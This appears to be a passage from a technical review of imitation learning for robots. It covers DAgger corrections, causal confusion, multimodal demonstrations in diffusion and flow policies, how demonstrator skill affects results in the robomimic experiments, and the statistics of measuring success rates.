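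Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game in which the kart can fall off a track floating in space. A linear model learned to steer from the game's images and a person's steering, with about 1,000 examples per lap. Extra laps of ordinary demonstration did not help because they looked alike and contained no recoveries. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off.

DAgger was also tested on Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so the cloned policy often got stuck right up against one. DAgger added those positions to the training data, and the policy learned to get out of them. The DAgger policy travelled about 2,980 units per stage out of a possible 4,200 to 4,300, or 3,030 when the planner kept a share of the control during training that halved each round.

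Foster and his co-authors prove that such interaction cannot improve on log-loss cloning in general without further assumptions about the policies. The kart result does not contradict them, because their theorem assumes that the model can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly, and a linear model almost certainly could not do this for the person's steering. Real robot policies are also imperfect models of their operators, so I expect corrections to remain useful in practice.

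The original method is awkward for people, who must indicate how they would steer while something else is steering. They cannot feel the effect of their commands, so they may steer worse than they normally would. In human-gated DAgger, the person watches and takes control when the policy is heading for trouble, and the policy learns from what the person does until they hand control back. The toilet-cleaning robot's 50 corrected runs follow this pattern. Takeovers produce natural movements, but they depend on the person noticing the problem in time. The seconds before a takeover often contain the policy's mistake, so copying them as if they were demonstrations would reinforce it.

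Gahlawat, Aboudonia and colleagues (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Imitation Learning*, list other variants that limit how much of a person's time they use by asking for help within a fixed budget or only in selected states. They also point out that a robot can drift without any imitation error, because of a gust of wind or an inaccurate model of its own motion. Correcting the policy's choices more often may not solve this, and their design adds a separate low-level controller to handle it.

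One can also deliberately push the demonstrator off course. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues added random noise to the executed actions while recording the actions the demonstrator intended. On HalfCheetah, one round of data collected this way worked about as well as DAgger when policies learned from the intended actions, but policies that learned from the noisy actions performed disastrously. The researchers recommend mixing in undisturbed recordings, because noise alone shifts the data away from the normal path. However, their demonstrators were trained policies, and a person holding a shaking robot arm may tire or change how they work. The researchers also acknowledge that random disturbances may be unsuitable for dexterous robots.

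### Imperfect and conflicting corrections

The DAgger bound measures the learner against the corrector, so the learner can meet it and still repeat the corrector's systematic errors. A takeover can also be worse than an ordinary demonstration because the person starts from a situation they would not have got into, such as a nut already slipping from the gripper.

Small imperfections in demonstrations may matter little. Gawas, Legrain and Rousseau (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation under Uncertainty*, trained policies to assign patients to physicians by copying an optimisation program. Letting the program stop within 2% of the best solution gave results comparable to those from near-optimal demonstrations, with about half the computation. This result is encouraging for approximate correctors, but a solver's small shortfall is quite different from a human habit that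 affects every correction.

Corrections from several people can also conflict. Suppose the kart is heading for a barrier, and one person steers hard left (−1) while another steers hard right (+1). A model trained on squared error will average the two, learn 0, and drive straight into the barrier. Plain DAgger cannot resolve this, since it adds both answers to the dataset.

*MEGA-DAgger* (2023) extends the method to several imperfect experts. It first filters unsafe demonstrations out of the training data. When the remaining demonstrations conflict, it scores the experts on scenario-specific measures and uses the scores to decide whose action to keep. In autonomous racing experiments, the learned policy outperformed both the experts and a policy trained with human-gated DAgger.

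This works because the safety test and the scores add information that the corrections lack. Someone has to write the test and the scores, which is fairly easy for a race and much harder for folding a shirt neatly. If the correctors disagree because they want different things, whoever chooses the score also chooses whose preference the robot will follow.

### Right predictions for the wrong reasons

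A policy can predict the demonstrator's actions very well and still depend on the wrong part of the observation. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, gives the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A policy whose input includes the light may learn to brake when the light is on, instead of when a pedestrian steps into the road.

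High accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose a recording contains 20 stops, each with 50 frames of braking, and the light comes on one frame after the driver presses the pedal. A policy that brakes only when the light is on will be right in 980 of the 1,000 braking frames, or 98%. But it will miss all 20 decisions to start braking, so it will never stop when driving on its own.

Collecting more of the same recordings does not help, because the light and the braking go together in all of them. De Haan and colleagues trained policies that could work with different subsets of the inputs, then ran test drives or asked an expert to find out which subset worked. Ten inputs have 1,024 subsets, so the search has to be selective. DAgger can also help, because the correlation breaks when the learner drives towards a pedestrian with the light off and the expert answers "brake". Wang and colleagues removed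 a similar clue from their data by taking each screenshot before the cursor reached the button.

A closely related fault is repeating the previous action. Suppose an operator holds the gripper still for 30 frames and then lifts it. A policy that always repeats its last action will be right in 29 of 30 cases but will never lift anything. Policies learn this fault more easily when they are given past frames. De Haan et al. report that a driving policy given past frames predicted human driving better than one without them, but drove worse.

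Ross and colleagues measured a milder dependence on past output in handwriting recognition, where a model reads a word one letter at a time. The model identified 82% of letters correctly without the previous letter as an input and 83.6% with it. However, that input was always the correct letter during training and the model's own guess in use. Using DAgger to train on the model's own guesses corrected this mismatch and raised accuracy to 85.5%, more than doubling the benefit of the extra input.

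More recent work suggests that policies can get useful information from earlier steps. According to Goyal, a 2026 study by Zeng and colleagues found that much of the advantage of chunking fades when the policy can use a longer history. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues note that chunking can also stop a robot from stalling where the demonstrators paused. A 40-step chunk that starts anywhere in the 30-frame pause above includes the lift, whereas a policy that predicts one action at a time has to start the lift at exactly the right frame.

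The policy may also lack information that the demonstrator had. Suppose a tool is in one of two identical drawers, and the operator remembers which. Across many recordings, operators open each drawer half the time and always find the tool. A robot trained to imitate them without that memory will open the wrong drawer half the time. It will not learn to check a label first, or to try the second drawer after finding the first one empty, because the operators knew where the tool was and never needed to do either.

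In their scheduling task, Gawas and colleagues compared demonstrator programs that knew in advance which patients would arrive with programs that planned for several possible futures. The programs that planned for several futures produced better learners, presumably because their choices made sense given what the learner could see. DAgger brought meaningful gains mainly when the demonstrator had full information. In the drawer example, DAgger would show the robot what to do at an empty drawer, but it would still not teach the robot to read the label.

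The Mario planner had the same kind of advantage because it could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. Even the best DAgger policy covered only about 70% of an average stage, although its simple model may explain part of the shortfall. For a robot, it is often better to close the information gap directly by adding a sensor, giving the policy a memory, or limiting the operator to what the robot's cameras show.

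## Different ways of doing the same task

Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left, steering −1, and half pass it on the right, steering +1. Both are correct. As with the conflicting kart corrections, a policy trained with squared error outputs the mean of the recorded actions, because the mean minimises the average of (a − aᵢ)². Here the mean is 0, so the robot hits the obstacle. If twice as many people go left as right, the mean is −0.33, and the robot still hits an obstacle that extends 0.5 to each side. It would avoid that obstacle only if more than three quarters of the demonstrators chose the same side.

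Minimizing absolute error gives the median instead of the mean, which is −1 for the 2:1 split. But with an even split, every action from −1 to +1 has the same loss, including 0.

Researchers call demonstrations multimodal when they show different ways of doing the same task, and they call each way a mode. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested averaging across modes on four simulated navigation tasks with 2 to 16 valid routes. The policy saw one image and had to output a 60-step path. A regression policy, which predicts a single answer for each observation, followed the average route and never succeeded on any task. It also failed every attempt with a surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways. Predicting many steps at once did not help, because a policy can average whole sequences as well as single actions.

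### Keeping both options

A mixture density network outputs several bell curves instead of one action:

π(a|s) = Σₖ wₖ(s) N(a; μₖ(s), σₖ(s)²)

For the 2:1 split, the policy can put a weight of 2/3 on a curve centred at −1 and 1/3 on a curve centred at +1. It then picks a curve with probability equal to its weight and draws an action from that curve. Training with log loss moves the weights towards the recorded shares, as in the mixture result for pooled demonstrators. Engineers have to choose the number of curves in advance. If they choose too few, one curve stretches over two methods and its centre falls between them.

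Giving a mixture policy the right number of curves does not guarantee success either. In *Eliciting Compatible Demonstrations for Multi-Human Imitation Learning*, Gandhi, Karamcheti and colleagues (2022) used two curves, one for each operator in the combined data. The mixture policy did worse than ordinary regression in five of eight comparisons, although the regression policy had the advantage of pooling five networks.

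Behavior Transformers, which Nur Muhammad Shafiullah and colleagues introduced in 2022, turn the choice into classification. The method groups the recorded actions into clusters and stores the centre cⱼ of each. The network predicts a probability for every cluster and a small correction δⱼ(s), and the robot executes

a = cⱼ + δⱼ(s)

If the centres are −0.9 and +0.9, the policy might choose the left cluster and add a correction of −0.1 to its centre. The correction restores the precision that clustering loses. But if two methods fall into the same cluster, the correction averages them.

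Another approach uses a latent variable z, a short code for whatever the observation leaves undecided, such as the demonstrator's style. Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), from 2023, uses an encoder that sees the recorded actions during training and compresses them into z. A decoder then predicts the actions from z and the observation. The loss is

−E[log π(a|z,s)] + ω KL(q(z|a,s) ‖ p(z|s))

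where q is the encoder's distribution of codes and p is the distribution available when the robot acts without a recording to encode. The weight ω controls how closely the two must match. If it is too large, z carries no information about the method and the decoder averages again. If it is too small, the robot may draw codes that the decoder never learned to use. Datres and colleagues prove that identifying K equally common methods without error requires z to carry at least log K units of information, and that the most it can carry shrinks in proportion to 1/ω.

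They expect ACT's default of ω = 10 to produce policies that use a single method. In any case, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that ACT fixes z at its average value during evaluation. ACT's good results are therefore not evidence that it can choose between left and right.

InfoGAIL, from 2017, draws a code at the start of each attempt and keeps it until the end. The policy learns to behave in ways that a classifier cannot distinguish from the demonstrations. It earns extra reward when another network can recover the code from its behaviour, which encourages recognisably different behaviour for different codes. Keeping the code fixed discourages the policy from switching between behaviours midway, but the codes may end up separating fast driving from slow driving instead of left from right. Training also requires practice attempts.

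Diffusion and flow policies turn random noise into an action over several steps. To train a flow policy, engineers mix a recorded action a with noise z:

Iₜ = ta + (1 − t)z

The network takes this mixture, the observation, and t as input and learns to predict a − z, the direction from the noise to the action. To generate an action, the robot draws fresh noise and follows the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1. Diffusion policies similarly learn to remove noise, usually by predicting the noise itself.

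With an even split at the obstacle, the first prediction points towards the average of the two sides, because pure noise contains no information about the choice. As t grows, the predictions separate. If they were exact, every negative starting value would end at −1 and every positive one at +1. For the 2:1 split, the dividing line would move from 0 to about 0.43, and two thirds of the starting values would end on the left.

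A smooth network cannot jump from −1 to +1 at that line, so some starting values end in between, on the obstacle. In Datres and colleagues' tasks with two and four routes, flow policies made sharp transitions and succeeded in 100% and 99% of attempts. On the two tasks with 16 routes, they succeeded in only 47% and 41%, though they covered nearly every route. When the researchers interpolated between noise values that led to different routes, about half of the intermediate values produced invalid paths.

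### Switching midway and dropping an option

A policy can represent both methods correctly and still switch between them during a task. If it chose a side afresh at every step with even odds, it would choose the same side ten times in a row only about 0.2% of the time. Normally, once the robot has moved left, the odds shift toward left because demonstrators in that position kept going left. Switching is most likely while the observation still fits both methods.

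In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion policy to rotate a large cylinder with two robot arms. The policy sometimes alternated between clockwise and counterclockwise rotation and took longer than necessary. This happened even though it predicted 60 actions, or six seconds, at a time, which they chose because shorter predictions produced jerky motion. They suggest starting each new prediction from the previous one, but did not test this. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) reports a similar problem in simulated driving, where a basic diffusion policy could choose left or right but could be inconsistent in city driving without a set route.

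Diffusion policies can also drop a method altogether. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. They started the block 180° from its target, so that turning it clockwise or counterclockwise was equally good, and balanced the two directions in every training batch. Across ten training runs, the policies still used their preferred direction in 97.6% of attempts on average, and eight never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The preferred direction varied between runs, so neither direction was inherently easier.

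When the researchers replaced the trained network with a denoiser calculated directly from the demonstrations, the same sampling procedure produced both directions about equally often, so sampling did not cause the collapse. They attribute it to the random pairing of actions and noise in training, which does little to help the network separate the two methods. They instead paired each action in a batch with nearby noise, so that different regions of noise tend to lead to different methods. This raised the share of the less common direction from 2.4% to 35% without lowering performance on Push-T.

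On some other tasks, the recovered methods were unreliable. A humanoid robot that had always used the same arm began to use both equally, but its success rate fell from 75% to 60% on one task and from 100% to 90% on another. Each figure comes from one training run and at most 20 attempts, so the size of these drops is uncertain. In a simulated task with four methods, the one that the ordinary policy had dropped worked only 40% of the time.

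*Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for why policies lose some of the options demonstrators used. A recording contains one action for each observation, and detailed camera images almost never repeat. The same data could therefore come from people who choose freely between left and right, or from people who go left in one exact situation and right in a slightly different one. With little data, a diffusion policy can memorise the single action recorded with each image.

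They tested this on an artificial task with four valid options, using 1,000 examples. When each observation had one action, the policy repeated a single option at each training observation, and drawing 100 samples instead of 10 revealed almost no others. When the examples were ten observations with 100 actions each, the policy used all four options about equally. With 100,000 examples, one action per observation was enough. For smaller datasets, they recommend returning the demonstrator to exactly the same state several times, which is easy in a simulator but much harder when a person is handling a real object such as a crumpled shirt.

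### Why diffusion policies work

Cheng Chi and colleagues introduced Diffusion Policy in 2023 and credited its ability to represent multimodal behaviour as a major reason for its success. The argument is that people do the same task in different ways, and regression averages their methods while diffusion does not have to.

Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025), in *Much Ado About Noising*, tested this explanation on 28 common benchmarks. Earlier comparisons had often given the diffusion policy a better network as well as a different training method. Pan and colleagues used the same networks for flow and regression, giving the regression version zeros in place of noise. Regression then came within 5% of flow on most benchmarks. The remaining gaps were mainly on high-precision tasks, such as hanging up a tool.

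They also looked for multimodality where it should have been easiest to find, at deliberately ambiguous points such as the line of symmetry in Push-T. The flow policy's sampled actions still formed one cluster instead of two. Averaging 64 samples before acting, which would cause a collision at the obstacle, lowered success only from 97% to 95% on Push-T and from 80% to 76% on tool hanging.

Another test removed human variation from the tool-hanging data. With human demonstrations, flow succeeded 78% of the time and regression 58%. Pan and colleagues then recorded new demonstrations from a flow policy that always did the same thing in the same state. With these, flow succeeded 72% of the time and regression 64%. Pan and colleagues stress that a gap remained, but it shrank from 20 points to 8, so variation in the human data may explain a good part of the original gap on this task. The new demonstrations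 may also have been easier to copy for other reasons.

To find out what else helps, they built a policy that makes only two predictions. It first predicts an action from the observation. During training, it also learns to predict the recorded action from a mixture of 90% that action and 10% noise. When the robot acts, this second step refines the first prediction. Both steps use squared error, so the policy cannot represent both left and right, yet it matched flow across the benchmarks. On the hardest of four sets of LIBERO tasks, it scored 82.2%, compared with 81.6% for flow and 78.0% for the better regression policy. Adding noise without the second step did no better than regression, and using the second step without noise did worse.

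Pan and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from refining an action in several steps, with noise added during training to make the refinement robust. When they pushed the robot off its usual path, the policies with this combination produced actions closer to those that demonstrators used nearby, but they do not know why.

Datres and colleagues found little multimodality in most of the benchmarks. They estimated the average number of methods per situation at 1.00 to 1.07 for Push-T, LIBERO and Meta-World, and at most 1.23 for Kitchen. These averages could obscure a few important choices, since a second method in one situation out of fifty would raise the average only to 1.02. But Pan and colleagues sampled actions at the likely choice points and still found no separate methods. The collapsed Push-T policies of Zhang, Chen and colleagues also covered 95% of the target on average, although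 they nearly always used one direction.

Multimodality therefore does not explain most of the advantage of diffusion and flow policies on these benchmarks. The tissue-grasping result, where the estimate was 2.27 methods over 30 steps and regression never succeeded, suggests that multimodality can matter a great deal on other tasks. Even there, a latent-variable policy that had settled on one method succeeded 85% of the time, so a policy needs to avoid averaging the methods but does not always need to preserve all of them. It is not yet known whether the same is true of large models trained on many tasks and many people's data.

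### Asking people for compatible demonstrations

One can also reduce conflict between demonstrations before training. Gandhi and colleagues studied a task in which a robot puts a round nut on a peg. One operator moved across the table and then down to the nut, while another moved down first. A policy trained on 30 demonstrations from a proficient operator succeeded 13.3% of the time. Adding ten more from the same operator raised this to 26.7%, but adding ten from the least compatible operator instead lowered it to 7.3%.

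Their method scores each new action against the existing policy:

M(s,a) = 1 − min((π_base(s) − a)² / d, 1) if u(s) < h, and 1 otherwise

Here u(s) measures how much five networks trained on the original data disagree. If u(s) is at least h, the method treats the situation as unfamiliar and accepts any action. In familiar situations, the score falls as the new action gets further from the prediction. For the nut task, d is 0.35, so a squared difference of 0.07 gives a score of 0.8, and a squared difference of 0.35 or more gives a score of 0.

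New demonstrators watch five examples of the original method and then see a green or red light as they work. If more than 5% of their actions score 0, the system rejects the demonstration, replays the three least compatible stretches and shows a similar example from the original data.

Sixteen people took part in the nut task. Demonstrations from those without guidance lowered the policy's average success from 13.3% to 9.6%, while guided demonstrations raised it to 15.7%. The effect was larger on a real robot that had to slide a fried egg from a pan onto a plate. The original operator tilted the pan forward, but some newcomers tilted it sideways, and a policy trained on both kinds of demonstration moved sideways and forward before failing. Average success fell from 60% to 30% with unguided demonstrations and rose to 85% with guided ones. Only four people took part in the egg experiment, and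 they all recorded their unguided demonstrations first, so practice may explain some of the improvement.

The score is suitable only if the original data show one way of doing the task. If they contain equal numbers of left and right turns, all five networks may predict 0, and the method would reject both correct actions. The method also treats the first demonstrator's way of doing the task as the right one. This is reasonable for reaching a nut, but not when people want different results.

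### Consistency and its cost

Zhu and colleagues, at New York University and what is now the Robotics and AI Institute, tested how the consistency of demonstrations affects learning, using demonstrations generated by two planning programs. One planner explored random intermediate positions for a cylinder. The other moved it directly towards the goal and changed its grip only when an arm reached its limit. The researchers trained the same type of diffusion policy on each planner's demonstrations. Chip.pl, a Polish technology site, presented the work as a sign that robots may need more consistent examples rather than more complex ones.

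| Demonstrations | Success with varied planner | Success with direct planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

A hundred consistent demonstrations worked better than 5,000 varied ones. But the planner that produced the varied demonstrations also wandered and sometimes moved the cylinder away from its goal, so the comparison does not separate the effect of variety from the effect of inefficiency. It does not show that demonstrations using two equally direct methods would reduce performance as much.

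The researchers also trained a robot hand to turn a cube, using a planner that relied on a small library of fixed movements and grips. On a real hand, the policy succeeded in 15 of 24 attempts at each of two versions of the task. In its most common failure, the cube landed in a position absent from the demonstrations and the robot could not recover. Consistent demonstrations make the usual path easier to learn, but they can leave the policy with fewer examples of what to do outside it.

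Consistent demonstrations can also leave out a method that the robot later needs. If every demonstrator passes on the left and a cart later blocks that side, the policy has never learned to go right. Zhang, Chen and colleagues make this argument, but they tested only situations in which every method was available. The more common method can also be more brittle, as in a bin-tucking experiment covered under curation.

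Alternatives are especially useful when the robot can check several proposed actions before moving. Suppose only the right side is open. If the policy proposes going right 35% of the time, ten samples will include that option about 99% of the time, compared with about 22% if the policy proposes it 2.4% of the time. Chew Chia and colleagues found that collecting several actions from the same state substantially improved this kind of search on a simulated truck-unloading task, and also gave better results when they retrained the policy on the best actions found. Without such a check, a varied policy may choose the blocked side some of the time.

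How much variety to collect in the demonstrations depends on the amount of data and on what could change in the workspace. With a few dozen demonstrations and a fixed workspace, demonstrating one efficient method is safer. If routes are likely to be blocked, engineers can collect a consistent set of demonstrations for each method, label each set, and train π(a|s,c), where c is "left" or "right". The robot then switches methods only when c changes. Each method still needs enough demonstrations to work by itself, and something has to detect the cart and change the label.

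## How much demonstrator skill matters, and how it is measured

Few teams can have experts record every demonstration, so they need to know how much worse a policy performs when less skilled operators provide some of the data. Mandlekar and colleagues ran the classic experiment on this in 2021. Researchers still use their recordings, known as robomimic, and those who study curation often rerun the same tasks on selected demonstrations.

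### Six operators and six algorithms

Six people each recorded 50 demonstrations per task by using smartphones to control simulated robot arms, some from thousands of miles away. The dataset labels the two experienced operators "better", the two adequate ones "okay" and the two inexperienced ones "worse". On the square-nut task, demonstrations averaged 185 steps for the better pair and 357 for the worse pair, at 20 steps a second. A separate dataset contains 200 demonstrations from one experienced operator.

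Three of the algorithms only imitate the demonstrations. Plain cloning uses the current observation. The second adds a recurrent network that carries memory across ten steps, or half a second. Hierarchical cloning first predicts a situation to aim for, then the actions to reach it. The other three, IRIS, BCQ and CQL, are offline reinforcement learning methods, which also use a reward for completing the task. The researchers trained each algorithm three times with different random seeds. The table gives average success rates, in percent, on the square-nut task for policies that received the nut's exact position.

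| Demonstrations | Plain cloning | With memory | Hierarchical | IRIS | BCQ | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worse, 100 | 22.0 | 39.3 | 44.7 | 38.7 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Okay, 100 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 52.0 | 42.0 | 6.7 | 0.0 |
| Better, 100 | 58.7 | 66.0 | 61.3 | 60.0 | 32.0 | 0.7 |
| Worse and okay, 200 | 28.7 | 55.3 | 50.7 | 43.3 | 8.7 | 2.7 |
| Worse and better, 200 | 46.7 | 73.3 | 65.3 | 56.7 | 15.3 | 1.3 |
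| Okay and better, 200 | 56.7 | 74.0 | 63.3 | 56.7 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| All six operators, 300 | 52.7 | 78.0 | 60.7 | 52.7 | 14.0 | 0.7 |
| One experienced operator, 200 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 82.6 | 78.7 | 50.0 | 5.3 |

Demonstrator skill made a large difference here, but a smaller one on easier tasks. When the robot had to move a can into a bin, the policy with memory succeeded 92.0% of the time when trained on the worse pair's data and 99.3% when trained on the better pair's.

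Adding the worse pair's 100 demonstrations to the better pair's 100 lowered plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7%, but raised the policy with memory from 66.0% to 73.3%. So whether poor data hurts depends on the learner. The policy with memory can probably use half a second of recent movement to tell a slow, hesitant attempt from a quick one, and so keep the two styles apart instead of blending them. Memory added about 5 points with one operator's data and about 25 with six operators' data, which fits this explanation.

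The harm to plain cloning is better established than the benefit to the policy with memory, whose 7-point gain is not much larger than the variation between seeds. When the policies received camera images instead of the nut's position, the worse pair's data lowered plain cloning from 49.3% to 38.7%, and the policy with memory went from 60.0% to 57.3%.

Each group had only two people, so personal habits are also hard to separate from skill. Operators worked in pairs on a task with two robot arms, and each pair recorded 50 demonstrations. The policy with memory succeeded 18.7% of the time when trained on data from the two better operators, 22.7% with data from a better and a worse operator, and 7.3% with data from a better and an okay operator.

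Offline reinforcement learning did surprisingly poorly on the human demonstrations. One such method, BCQ, learns Q(s,a), an estimate of the return that follows from action a in state s. It samples several actions that resemble the recorded ones and takes the one with the highest estimate, which should help it ignore bad demonstrations. This worked on recordings of machine-trained agents, where BCQ lifted a cube in 91.3% of attempts, compared with 65.3% for plain cloning. But with all six people's data on the square-nut task, it succeeded in 14.0% of attempts, compared with 52.7% for plain cloning.

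Mandlekar and colleagues then gave BCQ the same kind of action generator as plain cloning, with the same settings, and it scored 4.0%. The remaining difference was that BCQ picked among the generated actions by their estimated value while cloning picked at random, so the estimates were making the choice worse. BCQ also did poorly on a simpler test, in which an operator recorded one success and one deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. It scored 44.7%, while the policy with memory, trained without labels marking the failures, scored 70.0%. Newer reinforcement learning methods have succeeded on human data, so these results reflect the limits of the algorithms of the time.

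### What a less skilled operator's demonstration is worth

Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *The Relative Value of Demonstration Data*, returned to the same recordings to work out how many of the worse pair's demonstrations do the work of one from the better pair. They trained policies with memory on 12 to 100 demonstrations and fitted parallel lines to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α_g + b log N

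Here p is the success rate, N is the number of demonstrations, and α_g depends on the group of operators. Setting the two groups' success rates equal gives the ratio of demonstrations they need:

k = exp((α_better − α_worse) / b)

On the square-nut task, k was 1.55 (95% interval 1.39 to 1.73), so about 62 demonstrations from the worse pair were as useful as 40 from the better pair.

Most of this difference came from slowness. Raising the time limit from the standard 25 seconds to 100 seconds reduced k to 1.11. At 100 demonstrations, the extra time raised the success rate of policies trained on the worse pair from 35% to 52%, but raised the rate for the better pair only from 55% to 57%. On the can task, k fell only from 1.88 to 1.61, so most of the gap there had some other cause. As with the discount factor γ, how much a slow demonstrator hurts measured performance depends on how much a late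 success is worth.

Mixing operators made their demonstrations less useful. If each demonstration kept its value, a set drawn half from each pair would need 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/1.55) = 1.22 times as many demonstrations as a set drawn only from the better pair, but it needed 13% more than that. This effect remained when training drew every demonstration equally often, so long recordings were not the main reason. With a 100-second limit, policies trained on 100 mixed demonstrations scored 47%, slightly below the 52% for policies trained on 100 from the worse pair. At 40 demonstrations, pooling data from the two better operators also gave worse results on average than using either operator's data alone.

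This fits Gandhi and colleagues' finding that proficient operators can be incompatible with one another. It also suggests that rating operators individually misses part of what makes a dataset good. *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns* (2026) defines quality as consistency between attempts, judged by what the policy can observe.

The penalty is consistent with the gain in the robomimic table, because the mixed set there was twice as large. Guo, Ren and colleagues estimate that adding 40 of the worse pair's demonstrations to 40 of the better pair's helps about as much as adding 18 more from the better pair, so each is worth less than half a good demonstration. The worse pair's demonstrations also take 1.93 times as long to record. If recording time is the only cost, replacing the better pair with the worse pair saves money only when the worse pair's hourly pay is below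 1 / (1.55 × 1.93), or about a third, of the better pair's.

### More demonstrations or better ones

How demonstrations are recorded can matter as much as who records them. *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* (2026) compares ordinary remote control with a system that helps the operator steer. A diffusion policy trained on the assisted recordings grasped the part in 19 of 20 attempts and inserted it in 9, while one trained on unassisted recordings grasped it in 6 and never inserted it. Both policies were trained on the same number of demonstrations, all successful, so filtering out failures would not have closed the gap.

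Better data is sometimes slower to collect. *FOMI* (2026) describes a device that records demonstrations without a robot. A pretrained policy succeeded 42.0%, 59.1% and 78.4% of the time after fine-tuning on 25, 50 and 100 of these demonstrations per task, and 70.5% of the time after fine-tuning on 25 teleoperated ones. People recorded 17.8 demonstrations in ten minutes with the device and 8.4 by teleoperation. In the half hour it takes to teleoperate 25 demonstrations, they could record about 53 with the device, which would probably give a success rate of about 60%. On these figures, teleoperation is still the better use of that half hour if a robot is available.

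*From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (Cowling, 2026) varied the number of demonstrations while keeping the operator fixed. A low-cost physical arm had to put a green ball in a basket and ignore two red ones. The paper compared ACT and Diffusion Policy, trained from scratch, with SmolVLA and π0.5, two pretrained vision-language-action models. The table gives success rates in percent, based on 40 attempts per cell, or 20 to 50 for Diffusion Policy.

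| Policy | 12 | 25 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 3 | 28 | 45 | 93 | 88 |
| π0.5 | 40 | 70 | 68 | 75 | 73 |
| SmolVLA | 5 | 10 | 53 | 35 | 38 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 30 | 50 | 20 | 40 |

Pretraining helped a lot with 12 or 25 demonstrations but had no measurable advantage at 100 or more. This doesn't show that π0.5 had learned all it could from 25, because every policy trained for a fixed number of steps. The models with 200 demonstrations therefore saw each frame about 17 times less often than those with 12, and π0.5 saw each frame only about twice. For π0.5, the choice of which weights to train mattered more than the amount of data. Training small adapters gave 4 successes in 110 attempts, while training the entire action-producing part of the model gave 130 in 200.

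### Choosing which version of a policy to test

Training produces a series of saved versions of a policy, called checkpoints. Validation loss, the loss on data held out from training, is a poor guide for choosing among a robot policy's checkpoints, although it is the usual criterion in most of machine learning. Trained on Mandlekar and colleagues' single-operator data, the policy with memory reached 84.0% on the square-nut task at its best checkpoint and 74.0% at its last, but only 7.3% at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Holding out 30% of the demonstrations instead of 10% did not help.

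Validation loss, like training loss, covers only situations that the operator reached and weights every moment equally. It can also be higher for a policy that strongly favors one of several good actions. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that gives each side 50% has an average loss of log 2, or about 0.69. A policy that goes left 99% of the time has a loss of about 2.3, though both avoid the obstacle. In the robomimic experiments, validation loss was lowest early in training, and success often kept rising while the loss got worse.

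Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, compared the action-prediction error of 82 checkpoints with their success in 930 attempts on a real arm. Within each type of policy, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the number of training demonstrations predicted success at least as well. Among policies trained on the same data with different random seeds, error did not predict success. Across policy types trained on 200 demonstrations, ranking by error nearly reversed the ranking by success, and the policy with the lowest error succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

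Testing every checkpoint and reporting the best one has the opposite problem. Mandlekar and colleagues ran 50 rollouts at each of 40 checkpoints and reported the highest success rate. If all 40 checkpoints had a true success rate of 70%, the highest measured rate would average about 83%. Their figures are therefore more useful for comparing methods than for predicting the success rate a user would get, and even the comparison favours methods whose performance varies widely. Engineers can avoid this by choosing a checkpoint with one set of rollouts and measuring its success with a fresh set, or by committing to the last checkpoint in advance, as Cowling did.

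### How uncertain a success rate is

Robot tests are slow, so many published success rates come from 10 to 50 attempts. The Wilson interval gives a range of true success rates compatible with k successes in n attempts. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) writes it as

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ = k/n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval. With 25 rollouts, 21 successes give an interval of about 65% to 94%, and 11 successes give about 27% to 63%. Those two policies probably do differ. With 10 rollouts, 8 successes give 49% to 94% and 5 give 24% to 76%, so the same comparison would settle very little.

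Smaller differences between policies take far more attempts to detect. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent attempts per policy. Starting both policies from the same positions helps, because the comparison then depends on the positions where only one succeeds. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) estimates that 57 such pairs can distinguish policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points. Scoring partial progress also helps. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that using these scores in a test that stops once the evidence is strong enough cut the number of attempts by up to 70%.

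The interval covers only the random variation between rollouts of one trained policy. When Cowling tested the same checkpoint twice on the same ten ball positions, the two scores differed by 2 successes on average. Retraining can change the score more. With 100 demonstrations, one Diffusion Policy seed scored 6 out of 10 and another scored 0 twice. To generalise about skilled and unskilled people, researchers need more demonstrators, because extra rollouts would not make robomimic's two inexperienced operators a representative sample.

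### Testing for inherited faults

Engineers can check whether a policy has copied a particular fault by looking for it in both the demonstrators' recordings and the policy's rollouts, because an overall success rate doesn't reveal this. Guo, Ren and colleagues measured the time from grasping the nut to finishing, counting only attempts with a single grasp. The worse pair of demonstrators took 1.74 times as long as the better pair, and policies trained on their data took 1.95 times as long as those trained on the better pair's, so the slowness carried over. With more demonstrators, engineers can leave out one person's data at a time and check whether a suspected habit disappears.

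Results for each person can also show differences that an average hides. *I3L* (2026) uses corrections from three operators of varying experience to train a robot to hang up mugs. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of the work that one operator took over fell from 34.6% to 19.9%, but another's fell only from 16.4% to 14.7%.

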